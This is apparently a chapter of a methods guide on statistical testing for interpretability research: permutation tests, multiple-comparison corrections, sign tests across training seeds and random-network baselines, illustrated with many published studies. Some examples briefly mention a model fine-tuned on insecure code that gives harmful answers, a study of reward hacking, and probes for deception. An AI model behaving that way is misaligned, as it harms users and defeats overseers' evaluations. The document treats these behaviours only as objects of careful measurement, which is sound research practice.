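The largest statistic is a fair summary only if the layers' statistics are on a similar scale. Activations often grow with depth. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that the magnitude of the top-ranked feature in the language model Qwen3-1.7B rose from 2.0 at layer 12 to 29.1 at layer 24. If a researcher took the largest raw difference across those layers, nearly all the maxima from the shuffled data would come from layer 24. The test would still be valid, but an effect at layer 12 would have almost no chance of reaching significance.

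One solution is to calculate the studentised difference, described in the section on textbook distributions, separately for each layer. Another is to use ranks, as in the example above. Probe accuracies are usually comparable already if every layer uses the same prompts and folds.

A third solution is to convert each statistic to its own layer's p-value and record the smallest p-value instead of the largest statistic. Meinshausen and colleagues point out that one round of shuffles is enough, without a second round for every shuffle, because the researcher can rank each shuffled statistic among all the shuffled statistics for the same layer. With eight prompts, this produces many ties.

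### Thirty-two thousand features and 200 shuffles

The same correction works for features of a sparse autoencoder, which involve many more tests. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave Qwen3-1.7B twenty introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and twenty practical ones, such as requests for recipes. They generated 100 responses to each prompt. Of the introspective responses, 1,633 used at least one of eight words such as "consciousness" and "reality". They looked for features, among about 32,000 at layer 20, that were more active in these responses than in 1,994 practical ones.

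For each feature, they subtracted its average activation in the practical responses from its average in the philosophical ones. The largest difference was 31.55. They then shuffled the responses among the groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, with 95% of them between 0.60 and 3.34, and none reached 31.55. The paper reports p < 0.005, which is correct because the add-one rule gives 1/201 ≈ 0.00498, just under 0.005.

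The paper focuses on feature 29108, whose difference was 11.87, although feature 32345 had the largest difference. The distribution of maxima also gives a corrected p-value for feature 29108. At most about five of the 200 maxima were above 3.34, so the p-value is no higher than 6/201, or 0.03.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had ranked the features by a different statistic, a z-score. They calculated it by subtracting the average difference across all features from each feature's difference, then dividing by the standard deviation of those differences. The z-scores were larger under shuffled labels than under real ones. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute this to the standard deviation, which consists mostly of noise when the labels are shuffled.

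Suppose, for example, that with the real labels, five of ten features have a difference of 10 and the other five have a difference of 0. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 5, so the largest z-score is 1. After a shuffle, one feature has a difference of 0.1 and the rest have 0. The average is now 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the largest z-score is 3, even though the largest difference is a hundred times smaller. Dividing by the spread across features removes the overall size of the differences, which is what the shuffle was supposed to reduce. Dividing each feature's difference by its own standard error across prompts avoids this problem.

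The raw difference was therefore the better choice, but the test shuffled labels across individual responses, and responses to the same prompt resemble each other. All responses to a prompt have the same label, philosophical or practical, so the test should have shuffled labels across the forty prompts. Under that shuffle, the difference for feature 32345 would have a standard deviation of about 5, even if the feature responded equally to every introspective prompt and never to a practical one. The average maximum would therefore be much larger than 1.43. The result would probably still be significant, since there are about 138 billion ways to divide forty prompts into two groups of twenty, but the reported gap between 1.43 and 31.55 makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

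### What the correction says about individual layers

A small corrected p-value for the best layer shows that at least one layer is linked to the labels. Concluding that the best layer itself is linked to them requires strong control, which means that the family-wise error rate stays at 5% even when some of the other layers have real effects. Meinshausen and colleagues show that the method provides strong control when each layer's p-value depends only on the labels and that layer's own data. A z-score calculated across features breaks this condition, because a strong effect in one feature changes the scores of all the others.

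Under strong control, every layer with a corrected p-value below 0.05 counts as significant, not just the best one. Significance doesn't show that the information first appears at those layers, since later layers receive it from earlier ones. It also doesn't show that the best layer is truly better than the second best, which would require a test of the difference between them.

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) compared distances between demographic groups inside the language model Mistral-7B with distances between the same groups' answers in real surveys. The comparison covered 1,024 attention heads and six types of group, such as combinations of age and political party. In 2,000 shuffles of the group labels, the best head often had a sizeable correlation by chance. The top 5% of these best-head correlations began between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. With the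 real labels, the best head's correlation was above that cutoff for all six types.

Robbani then repeatedly split the groups in half and chose the best head each time. For combinations of religion and party, one head came out best in 87 of 200 splits. For race and religion, no head came out best more than 22 times, although the corrected p-value was 0.0155. There was fairly good evidence for a link but poor evidence about which head was involved.

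The max-statistic method corrects the p-value, but the best head's correlation is still an overestimate, because the search favours heads whose correlations are high partly by chance. For age and party, the highest correlation was 0.74, but it fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 when Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and measured it on another. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

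### Naming one layer in advance

A researcher who names a single layer before seeing the results doesn't need to correct for the others. Robbani provides a direct comparison in a second experiment, which put activations from a prompt about one demographic group into a prompt about another and checked whether the predicted survey answers moved towards the first group's real answers. Each type of group had twelve pairs. The test reversed the signs of the twelve average effects in all 4,096 possible ways, using the same reversals at all 32 layers.

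For combinations of race and political ideology, the strongest effect was at layer 11, with a t-statistic of 3.22. Its p-value was 0.066 under the max-statistic method, which accounts for picking the best of 32 layers, but would have been 0.0020 if layer 11 had been chosen in advance. A Bonferroni correction multiplies 0.0020 by 32, which gives about 0.064, so the max-statistic method had no advantage here.

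Robbani could treat layer 11 as fixed because a head in that layer had stood out in the earlier comparison with surveys, before the activation swaps. This is reasonable because the two experiments measured different things. But Robbani acknowledges that the head was first noticed because it kept appearing in lists of the best heads, and that nobody has yet repeated the study with the head registered beforehand. The p-value of 0.0020 is also below the Bonferroni cut-off for the study's twelve fixed-layer tests, which is 0.0042, as in the example with twelve layers.

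Testing only one layer named in advance may miss an effect in another layer. With very few units, a good compromise is to combine the layers into one statistic chosen in advance, such as the average of their standardised differences. This is a single test, so a perfect result with eight prompts can still have a p-value of 1/70. Braun similarly tested one preregistered contrast between layers. Averaging works well when the effect is spread across many layers but badly when it is confined to one.

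### Corrections across models and claims

The max-statistic method requires a shuffle that applies to all the tests at once. This works for several models that read the same prompts, but not for experiments with different prompts or different kinds of label. Those experiments need a correction that uses only the p-values.

The Holm procedure sorts m p-values from lowest to highest. It compares the lowest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It controls the family-wise error rate as Bonferroni does and never rejects fewer hypotheses, but the lowest p-value must still pass Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/m. If twelve layers each had a p-value of 1/70 (about 0.014), none would be significant, because the first threshold would be 0.05/12 (about 0.004).

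The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false positives among the rejected hypotheses. It finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and rejects the k hypotheses with the lowest p-values. If four of the twelve layers separate the eight prompts perfectly, their p-values of 0.014 are below 0.05 × 4/12 = 0.017, so all four pass. This can be useful for listing layers to investigate. But one coincidence can produce perfect separation in four similar layers, so four passing layers are little more evidence than one. The procedure is also only guaranteed to control the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or have a suitable form of positive correlation. Under a stricter version that allows any kind of dependence, no layer would pass unless at least eleven separated the prompts perfectly.

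*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses the Holm correction for its eight main tests, which cover two tasks, two models and two kinds of control. Each test compares the effect of deleting a chosen direction from a model with the effects of deleting 500 random ones. The lowest possible p-value is 1/501, or 0.016 after Holm multiplies it by eight. All the corrected values were 0.02 or lower. With only 100 random directions, the lowest possible corrected value would have been 8/101 = 0.079, so none of the eight tests could have passed.

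In their study of word meaning in vision models, Gjølbye and colleagues applied the Holm correction across fourteen models when comparing synonyms with competing words, and Benjamini–Hochberg when comparing the models with text and speech encoders. Their tables give uncorrected p-values, so the 0.039 for the untrained network is not adjusted for the tests on the other thirteen models.

### Choices made before the test

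If a researcher keeps the best result from twelve layers, three metrics and two token positions, they have to search all 72 combinations again for each shuffle. Choosing among prompt sets is also part of the search. Suppose someone writes three independent sets of eight prompts, tests each, and reports the only one with perfect separation. The chance of at least one perfect set is 1 − (69/70)³ = 0.042, about three times the 0.014 for a single set.

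*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) measures this effect in a study of the language model Gemma 4 31B. Four attention heads mattered most for a task, and all four were among the top 38 of 192 heads on a measure of text copying. Shuffling the scores among the heads gave these p-values:

| Choices repeated in each shuffle | p-value |
|---|---|
| None: text copying, top 38 | 0.0013 |
| Best of three measures, top 38 | 0.0013 |
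| Text copying, best of top 30, 38 or 50 | 0.0037 |
| Best of three measures and three thresholds | 0.0133 |

Counting both choices made the p-value ten times as high, though still below 0.05. The p-value in the second row looks too low, because counting three unrelated measures should roughly triple it, as happens between the third and fourth rows.

Some choices are harder to write into a program. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found ten words that met their criteria for philosophical vocabulary and used their judgement to keep eight. They report that using all ten would have increased the philosophical group from 1,633 responses to 1,775, so readers can see how much the decision affected the group's size.

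When a program makes the analysis choices, it can repeat them exactly on each shuffle. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) searches a network for components that carry the effect of a piece of evidence. To build a null distribution, it shuffles labels within matched pairs and repeats the search with the same shortlist sizes, search budget, thresholds and stopping rule. It then applies the Holm correction across targets. A researcher who can't automate a choice should make it on separate prompts, then write down the layer, metric, token position and prompt set before testing on the remaining prompts.

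## Using agreement in sign across seeds

A shuffle within one trained network can show that its internals are linked to the labels, but not that the link would recur in a network trained from a different seed. To test that, a researcher has to train networks from several seeds, measure the effect in each, and count how often it has the predicted sign.

### What a seed can change

Papers use "seed" for several kinds of randomness. Agreement across seeds only supports claims about whatever the seeds changed.

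| What the seeds change | What stays the same | Claim that agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | Architecture and training data | Training this way tends to produce the effect |
| Initial weights only | Data order as well | The effect doesn't depend on the starting weights |
| Added weights and data order in fine-tuning | The pretrained model | Fine-tuning this model tends to produce the effect |
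| Initial weights of a sparse autoencoder | The model and its activations | The autoencoder finds the same features each time |
| Probe initialisation or data split | The model and the pool of prompts | The probe's result is stable for this model |
| Choice of prompts | The model | The effect holds for other prompts of this kind |

*Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) is an example of the second row. It trained a small language model from five sets of initial weights, with the data seed fixed. The run it had relied on in an earlier experiment was the worst of the five. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) is an example of the third row. Its seeds set both the starting values of the added weights and the order of the examples. Results varied between runs by roughly twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected from a benchmark of 1,000 items.

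Seeds that only refit a probe reuse the same model. Ridge regression has a single best set of weights, so five starting points produce the same probe five times, and agreement in sign across all five counts as one observation. In other probing experiments, results do vary with the seed. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), which looked for grammatical information in language models, three seeds gave probe accuracies of 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 for one Gemma model, and exactly 0.625 each time for one Llama model. All the published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 48 items, so the gap between 0.479 and 0.625 would be seven items.

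*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) used five seeds to redraw the prompts, data splits and control directions, but kept the same models. Intervals that allowed for variation between models were two to three times wider than those that allowed only for variation between pairs of models, and the paper used the wider ones throughout.

### How far interpretability results vary

Broad patterns often stay the same when a model is retrained with a different seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained language models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size, and found performance and internal representations largely stable, with some exceptions. *Logic Before Language* (2026) measured how similar each layer of a model was to every other layer. These patterns of similarity correlated above 0.99 across three seeds.

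Individual components are much less stable. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) looked for induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed it last time. Three networks began with the same random weights in their main layers but differed in their token embeddings, data order and tokenizer. Each developed induction heads, but no head was an induction head in more than one of them. When the main layers instead came from a network that already had induction heads, the lists of induction heads overlapped by 83% to 87%.

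Sparse autoencoders also learn different features from different seeds, even when the underlying model stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the initial weights of an autoencoder with 131,000 features and found that just 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found this less damaging than it sounds. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and predicting text, and the unstable ones often came from the same small region of activation space, which different autoencoders divided differently.

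Studies of circuits report different levels of stability because they varied different things. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its search on the same models with three seeds and different prompts, and the circuits overlapped by 80% to 100%. *Certified Circuits* (2026), whose method is designed for stability, ran 40 seeds on image classes and got an average overlap of 97%. But *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits changed considerably when it resampled the data, especially in larger models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that rewording the prompts tends to activate different circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) explicitly does not attribute the instability it measured to random seeds, and its circuits were still more stable than random ones of the same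 size (0.27 against 0.42 on its instability score). None of these results shows whether a newly trained model would develop the same circuit.

A test across seeds needs a measurement that means the same thing in every network. A claim such as "head 5 in layer 3 tracks deception" will usually fail across seeds because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Researchers can instead test whether the best head tracks deception better than the best head under shuffled labels, provided they repeat the search for the best head in each network.

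Controls need several seeds too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) deleted a random set of heads from Pythia 1B as a control, and the model's score on an induction test rose from 4% to 36%. Eight more random sets averaged 8% and none exceeded 28%, so the original seed had produced the most extreme control of the nine.

### Counting plus signs

The sign test gives each run a plus if the effect goes in the predicted direction and a minus if it goes the other way. Under the null hypothesis, each sign is a fair coin flip, independent of the others. There are 2ⁿ equally likely sequences of n signs, and C(n, j) of them contain exactly j pluses. The one-sided p-value for k pluses is therefore

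p = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ.

If seven of eight runs have a plus sign, the one-sided p-value is 9/256 = 0.035, because eight of the 256 possible sign sequences have exactly one minus and one has none.

| Pluses | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.035 | 0.070 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 |
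| 18 of 20 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |

With n seeds, the smallest possible p-value from a sign test is 1/2ⁿ, or twice that if the test is two-sided. Five seeds can therefore give a p-value below 0.05 only if the researcher fixed the direction in advance.

The last row comes from Bogdan, who compared two measures of how sentences in a model's reasoning influence each other. Each of 20 responses had between 1,000 and 40,000 pairs of numbers. Pooling them would have produced a very small p-value from more than 100,000 related points. Bogdan instead calculated one correlation per response and reported that 18 of the 20 were positive. This count shows that the pattern recurs across responses, but not whether it recurs across training runs.

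Ties are common when each run's score comes from a small test set. Suppose seven runs improve and one doesn't change. Discarding the tie leaves seven of seven, with a p-value of 0.008. Counting it as a failure gives seven of eight, with a p-value of 0.035. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), which uses the simulation seed as its unit, discards ties unless otherwise stated. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts them as failures, which is the better rule if the claim is that most runs improve. The researcher should choose the rule before seeing any ties.

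The sign test can also miss an effect that is real in every run but changes direction. *Instability Floors* (2026) showed that McNemar's test, which is a sign test on the pairs whose two yes-or-no outcomes differ, had almost no power to detect an effect whose direction alternated between cases. In interpretability, the sign of an effect may be arbitrary. A principal component can point either way, so half the seeds might score deceptive prompts higher and half lower. The researcher should choose each component's orientation using one set of prompts and measure the sign of the effect on another.

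### How many runs to train

With five seeds, the sign test has little power unless nearly all training runs give an effect with the predicted sign. If 80% of runs do, the chance that all five will is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With eight seeds, the chance that at least seven will is 50%.

| Runs | Pluses needed | False positive rate | Power if 80% go the right way | Power if 95% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 33% | 77% |
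| 6 | 6 | 1.6% | 26% | 74% |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 50% | 94% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 38% | 91% |
| 11 | 9 | 3.3% | 62% | 98% |
| 16 | 12 | 3.8% | 80% | Over 99% |

Ten runs have less power than eight because eight pluses out of ten give a p-value of 0.055, just above the cut-off. A researcher with ten runs would do better to add an eleventh or use one of the tests below that take the size of the effect into account.

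Pairing runs by seed can make the sign of each difference more reliable. Suppose two training methods truly differ by one point, and results under each have a standard deviation of one point. If the two runs in a comparison are unrelated, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 and the right sign 76% of the time. If they share a seed and their results have a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation falls to 0.71 and the sign is right 92% of the time. The chance that all five of five comparisons have the right sign rises from 25% to 66%. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) similarly links the chance of getting the right sign to the size of the effect relative to its standard error. Pairing helps only if a shared seed makes the two results similar, which isn't guaranteed when the training methods differ a lot.

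### Finding each seed's own centre

Before taking the sign of each seed's score, the researcher has to decide what counts as zero. The safest choice is to shuffle the labels within each seed, repeat the analysis on each shuffle, and subtract the median of that seed's shuffled scores from its real score.

Zero is the wrong baseline for mutual information because chance pushes the score above zero in every run, so five out of five positive signs would be guaranteed. The mean of the shuffled scores is a better baseline, but it makes the sign test far too strict. In the earlier example of twelve items with three codes, the shuffled scores averaged 0.155 bits, but only 35% of them were above that average because a few high values pulled it up. Five independent null runs would therefore all exceed their means only 0.5% of the time. The median is better still because it splits the shuffled scores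 as evenly as ties allow.

Nominal chance, such as 50% for two classes, can also be the wrong centre for the null distribution of accuracy. *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses* found that when each class contains several subclasses, differences between the subclasses raise accuracy even if the classes themselves don't differ. Differences between prompt templates could likewise raise a deception probe's accuracy in every seed. The paper corrects for this by shuffling labels by subclass, so that the null distribution has the same upward bias.

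*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found above-chance accuracy on pure noise whenever the validation method mixed training and test data. Combrisson and Jerbi had attributed the same pattern to small samples, but the later paper found that a proper train/test split removed the bias at every sample size.

An untrained network can score above nominal chance. The one in the word-meaning study by Gjølbye and colleagues scored 18.3%, while nominal chance for six categories of 64 nouns each is 63/383, or 16.4%. If other untrained networks show the same small excess, someone using a sign test against 16.4% would mistake it for a finding.

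Nominal chance is sometimes an adequate baseline. In *Spatial and Feature-selective Attention Have Distinct, Interacting Effects on Population-level Tuning*, the average shuffled scores were between 0.000 and 0.015 on a scale where chance is zero, but this was known only because the shuffles had been run. For this reason, *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* replaced its preregistered t-tests against theoretical chance with a null distribution built from 1,000 shuffles within each participant.

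A further problem is that the true values of accuracy and mutual information can't be below chance. *Evidence against the Detectability of a Hippocampal Place Code* points out that the average accuracy in a population is above chance if even one person has a real effect. The same applies to training runs. If 40% of runs contain strong information and the rest contain none, about 70% of the centred scores will be positive, made up of the 40% with information and half of the other 60%. With enough seeds, the sign test will reject the null hypothesis even though most runs have no effect.

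It is useful to report how many runs pass their own shuffle tests. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* uses such counts to estimate how common an effect is. A simple version assumes that every run with a real effect passes and that 5% of runs without one pass by chance. If five of eight runs pass, the estimated prevalence is (5/8 − 0.05)/0.95, or 61%. Real tests miss some effects, so the true prevalence could be higher, and an estimate from only eight runs is very uncertain.

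### Using the sizes as well as the signs

Two other tests use the same 2ⁿ sign patterns but also use the size of each effect. The sign-flip test keeps the sizes fixed and compares the observed average with the averages under every possible pattern of signs. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test does the same after replacing the sizes with their ranks.

Suppose eight seeds have centred effects of 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 and −7 percentage points. The sizes of the negative effects add up to 7. Only five of the 256 possible sign patterns have a negative total of 7 or less: the one with no negatives, and those where only the 4, 5, 6 or 7 is negative. The sign-flip p-value is therefore 5/256. In the Wilcoxon test, the 7 has rank 4, and seven patterns have negative ranks that add up to 4 or less, so the p-value is 7/256. In the sign test, nine patterns have at most one negative, so the p-value is 9/256.

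| Test | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value | One-sided p-value if −7 were −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 9/256 = 0.035 | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 7/256 = 0.027 | 0.055 | 25/256 = 0.098 |
| Sign-flip | 5/256 = 0.020 | 0.039 | 65/256 = 0.254 |

The last column shows why the choice of test should depend on the claim. With one run at −30, most runs still improve, but the average improvement is doubtful. The sign test suits a claim about most runs, and the sign-flip test suits a claim about the average. The Wilcoxon test is a compromise that limits the influence of one extreme run. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) uses the Wilcoxon test and treats each experimental configuration as one unit, however many images it includes.

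The last two tests gain their extra power by assuming that the effects are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. The sign test assumes only that positive and negative effects are equally likely. When every run's effect has the same sign, all three tests give the same p-value, so with five seeds none of them can give a p-value below 1/32.

Seeds can disagree in sign even when their average is fairly stable. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared methods for compressing language models in eight settings, with five seeds each. In five settings, at least two seeds disagreed about which method was better. In three of those five, the same method still had the better five-seed average in more than 95% of resamples. The paper warns that resampling only five seeds gives limited information about what other seeds would do.

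### What published tests had as their units

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses sign-flip tests to study why fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. One experiment measured how much the first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards harmful answers, compared with the same code presented as educational. The push was stronger without the educational framing for 52 of 75 prompts. None of 10,000 random sign flips produced an average difference as large as the observed one, so the p-value was 1/10,001, the lowest possible with that many flips. The sign test gives a weaker result, about 0.0006, because it ignores the size of each difference.

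Grouping paraphrases of a prompt into one cluster changed another of Nadaf's results. Preventing fine-tuning from changing certain directions in the weights reduced the model's preference for harmful answers, with a one-sided p-value of 0.033 across 195 rows. Across the 75 clusters, the estimated reduction was larger, but the p-value rose to 0.052.

A third test shows how a one-sided p-value can mislead when read without its direction. Nadaf predicted that mixing bad data from four domains would have more effect than adding up separately trained changes. On one of two measures, the difference was strongly in the opposite direction. The one-sided p-value was therefore 1.0, which alone would suggest no effect, but the two-sided p-value was the lowest the test could give.

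All of Nadaf's results come from one base model, and flipping signs across prompts keeps the trained networks fixed. Nadaf therefore added the variation between training seeds to the intervals for the four-domain experiment. On the main measure, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.21, compared with an effect of 12.6, so retraining made little difference to that measure.

*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) trained a separate brain-signal decoder for each of nine participants, so the lowest p-value an exact one-sided test can give is 1/512, or 0.00195. Small deliberate distortions of the signals reduced average accuracy by 24 to 34 percentage points for three kinds of decoder, each with a p-value of 0.002. Accuracy therefore fell for all nine participants with every kind of decoder, but the p-values can't show which of the three drops is best supported. A privacy experiment in the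 same paper had only three seeds, which raises the lowest possible p-value to 0.125, and Bindra treated its results as descriptive.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) had the same problem. Its three paired runs differed by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, all in the same direction, so the sign test gives a p-value of 1/8 one-sided and 1/4 two-sided. The paper concluded that the t-based 95% interval for the mean difference, −0.023 to 0.069, was too wide to rule out a useful benefit. It did not count repeated prompts as extra training runs.

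When seeds aren't paired, the researcher can shuffle the names of the training methods among the runs. Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) did this with ten seeds per method in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*. One change to how networks learned an invented language raised topographic similarity from 0.244 to 0.270, with a p-value of 0.023. The reported standard errors, 0.002 and 0.001, don't fit that p-value. With errors that small, the two methods' scores would barely overlap, and the p-value would be close to 0.00001, the smallest value the test can give. Either the errors leave out some of the variation between seeds or the test used different numbers.

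### Seeds that share a data set

Fisher's and Stouffer's methods for combining p-values both require the p-values to be independent. P-values from shuffle tests run in each seed aren't independent when the seeds are tested on the same prompts with the same labels. Fisher's method adds up −2 ln p across k tests and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Stouffer's method converts each p-value to a z-score and divides the sum of the z-scores by √k.

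Suppose five networks all rank the eight prompts from the first section in the same order, perhaps by length, and the labels happen to separate them perfectly. Each network has a p-value of 1/70. Fisher's method combines these into 0.000006 and Stouffer's into 0.0000005. Both methods assume the p-values are independent, but here all five result from the same coincidence. The correct test applies each shuffled labelling to all five networks and averages their scores. Only one labelling in 70 matches the real average, so the p-value is still 0.014.

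The sign test is vulnerable to the same coincidence. If the labels are meaningless and all five networks rank the prompts identically, their signs will always agree. The deceptive total is above its middle value of 18 in 31 of the 70 labellings, so all five signs are positive 44% of the time, not 3%. On shared prompts, the sign test can only show that new training runs would tend to give the same result on those prompts. The joint shuffle tests whether the result would hold for other prompts.

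Sharing prompts across networks also makes a shortcut from brain imaging unsuitable. *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli* ran only 25 shuffles per participant, then repeatedly picked one at random from each participant and averaged them to get 10,000 group results. This works when participants have separate trials, but when networks share prompts, mixing different shuffles would remove the coincidences the networks have in common and make the null distribution too narrow.

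The best solution is to give each seed its own independently drawn prompts. Each sign then reflects both a new network and new data, so agreement in sign across all five seeds is evidence about both. Fisher's and Stouffer's methods for combining p-values are also valid then.

Even with separate prompts, what counts as an independent unit depends on the claim. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) compared two versions of a method in 60 trials, and one version won every time. Treating the trials as independent gives a p-value of 2⁻⁶⁰. The paper also grouped them into 15 blocks with separate data, which gives 2⁻¹⁵, or 0.00003. The trials used only three models, so for a claim about models in general the p-value is 2⁻³, or 0.125.

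### Adding seeds after a miss

A researcher who finds the same sign in four out of five seeds will want to train more networks, which is reasonable if the p-value accounts for the extra test. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a training method with four baselines using five seeds and found no significant difference in one noisy setting. With fifteen seeds, the p-value was below 0.002 for every baseline. A simulation suggested that the test had 33% power with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen, so the first result wasn't surprising. Even if the fifteen seeds included the original five, doubling the p-values to account for testing twice would leave them below 0.004.

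Results closer to the cut-off don't have that margin. Suppose a researcher accepts five out of five, and otherwise trains three more networks and accepts seven out of eight. If there is no effect:

1. Five out of five has a probability of 1/32, or 8/256.
2. To succeed at the second look, the researcher needs exactly one minus among the first five and three more pluses. The minus has five possible positions, so the probability is 5/256.

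The total false positive rate is 13/256, or 5.1%, which is just over 5% even though each test is valid by itself, at 3.1% and 3.5%. Someone who repeats the sign test after every new run, up to 20 runs, will get a false positive about 10% of the time.

The researcher can fix the problem by training six networks first and accepting the result if all six signs are plus. They train two more only if exactly one of the six is minus, and then accept the result if both new signs are plus. The false positive rate is 4/256 + 6/256 = 3.9%. If 80% of runs go the right way, this plan has 51% power, about the same as always training eight networks, but needs only 6.8 runs on average.

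Dropping a run has a similar effect to adding one. A researcher who trains six networks, finds a reason to exclude the one that disagrees, and reports five out of five has a false positive rate of 7/64, or 11%. Researchers should set rules for excluding failed runs, such as those whose training loss never fell, before anyone measures the effect.

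## What a passed shuffle test leaves open

A low p-value from a label shuffle is evidence that activations and labels are connected. It doesn't show where the connection comes from or whether the model uses it. The words in the prompts might predict the labels so well that any network would pass the test. Even if the connection comes from training, it may not affect what the model writes.

Shuffling labels can't distinguish these possibilities, because it breaks the connection whatever its source. Each rival explanation needs its own null distribution.

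| Rival explanation | Null distribution | What a low p-value then supports |
|---|---|---|
| The labels fit the activations by luck | Shuffled labels | Labels and activations are connected |
| Any network of this design would show the connection | Networks with random weights | The trained network differs from an untrained one |
| The information is already in the token embeddings | Trained embeddings, random weights in the later layers | The later layers add something |
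| The network learned which words occur together but nothing about their order | Networks trained on shuffled text | Word order mattered in training |
| Any change of this size would affect the output | Random directions with similar geometry | The effect depends on the direction |
| The fitting procedure finds influential directions whatever the labels are | Directions fitted to shuffled labels | The effect depends on the labels |

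The shuffled-text null takes the most computing time, because the researcher has to train each comparison network from scratch.

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) calls the choice of null one of its most consequential decisions. It ranks shuffling features as its weakest control. Its strictest check takes the 95th percentile of each null distribution and requires the real result to exceed the highest of these values.

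### Probes that work on untrained networks

Suppose someone gives eight film reviews to a network with random weights. The four positive reviews contain the word "great", and the reviews are otherwise identical. The network has learned nothing, but it gives "great" the same vector every time, so the positive reviews have different activations from the negative ones. A probe tested by leaving out one review at a time classifies all eight correctly. Of the 70 ways to label four reviews positive and four negative, only the real labelling and its mirror image give a perfect score, so the label-shuffle p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

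That p-value is correct, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. To find out whether training contributed anything, the researcher has to compare the trained network with random ones. If 100 random networks also get all eight reviews right, the trained network's p-value is 101/101, or 1.

In *Learning to Read Out*, probes on an untrained language model scored 0.86 to 0.89 on three tasks about numbers, while probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed below 0.56. The paper attributes the high scores to the probe learning a value for each number from its token. The folds kept each pair of numbers together, but the same number could still appear in both training and test data. The paper therefore doesn't treat these scores as evidence that the model compares numbers.

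Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turned the comparison with random networks into a general test. The title refers to the salmon in the brain scanner, whose "activity" disappeared once researchers corrected for multiple tests. That correction doesn't help with the film reviews, where the link between words and sentiment is real. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and its authors have since revised it. The test has four steps:

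1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record a score, such as probe accuracy.
2. Replace the network's weights with random ones, keeping the architecture and the data.
3. Apply the same method again, including any fitting, and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and use the add-one formula to get the p-value.

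Méloux and colleagues used 100 random networks for each of three tasks, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/101. They tested every probe with ten-fold cross-validation.

| Task | Model and data | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT, 1,000 sentences | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | Accuracy highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
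| Latitude and longitude from place names | Pythia-160M | Much better, even from the embeddings alone | Final layers significantly better |

For the third task, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the later layers had random weights. A linear probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates (an R² of about 0.45). Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures how much the random networks differ from each other. Networks with the same embeddings probably score almost alike, so even a modest gain in R² can be many standard deviations.

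A claim that a network learned to represent deception during training needs the label shuffle as well as a comparison with random networks. Suppose a trained network orders eight prompts by length, random networks don't, and the deceptive prompts happen to be the four longest. The trained network could match the labels better than all 100 random ones, even though it does so by luck.

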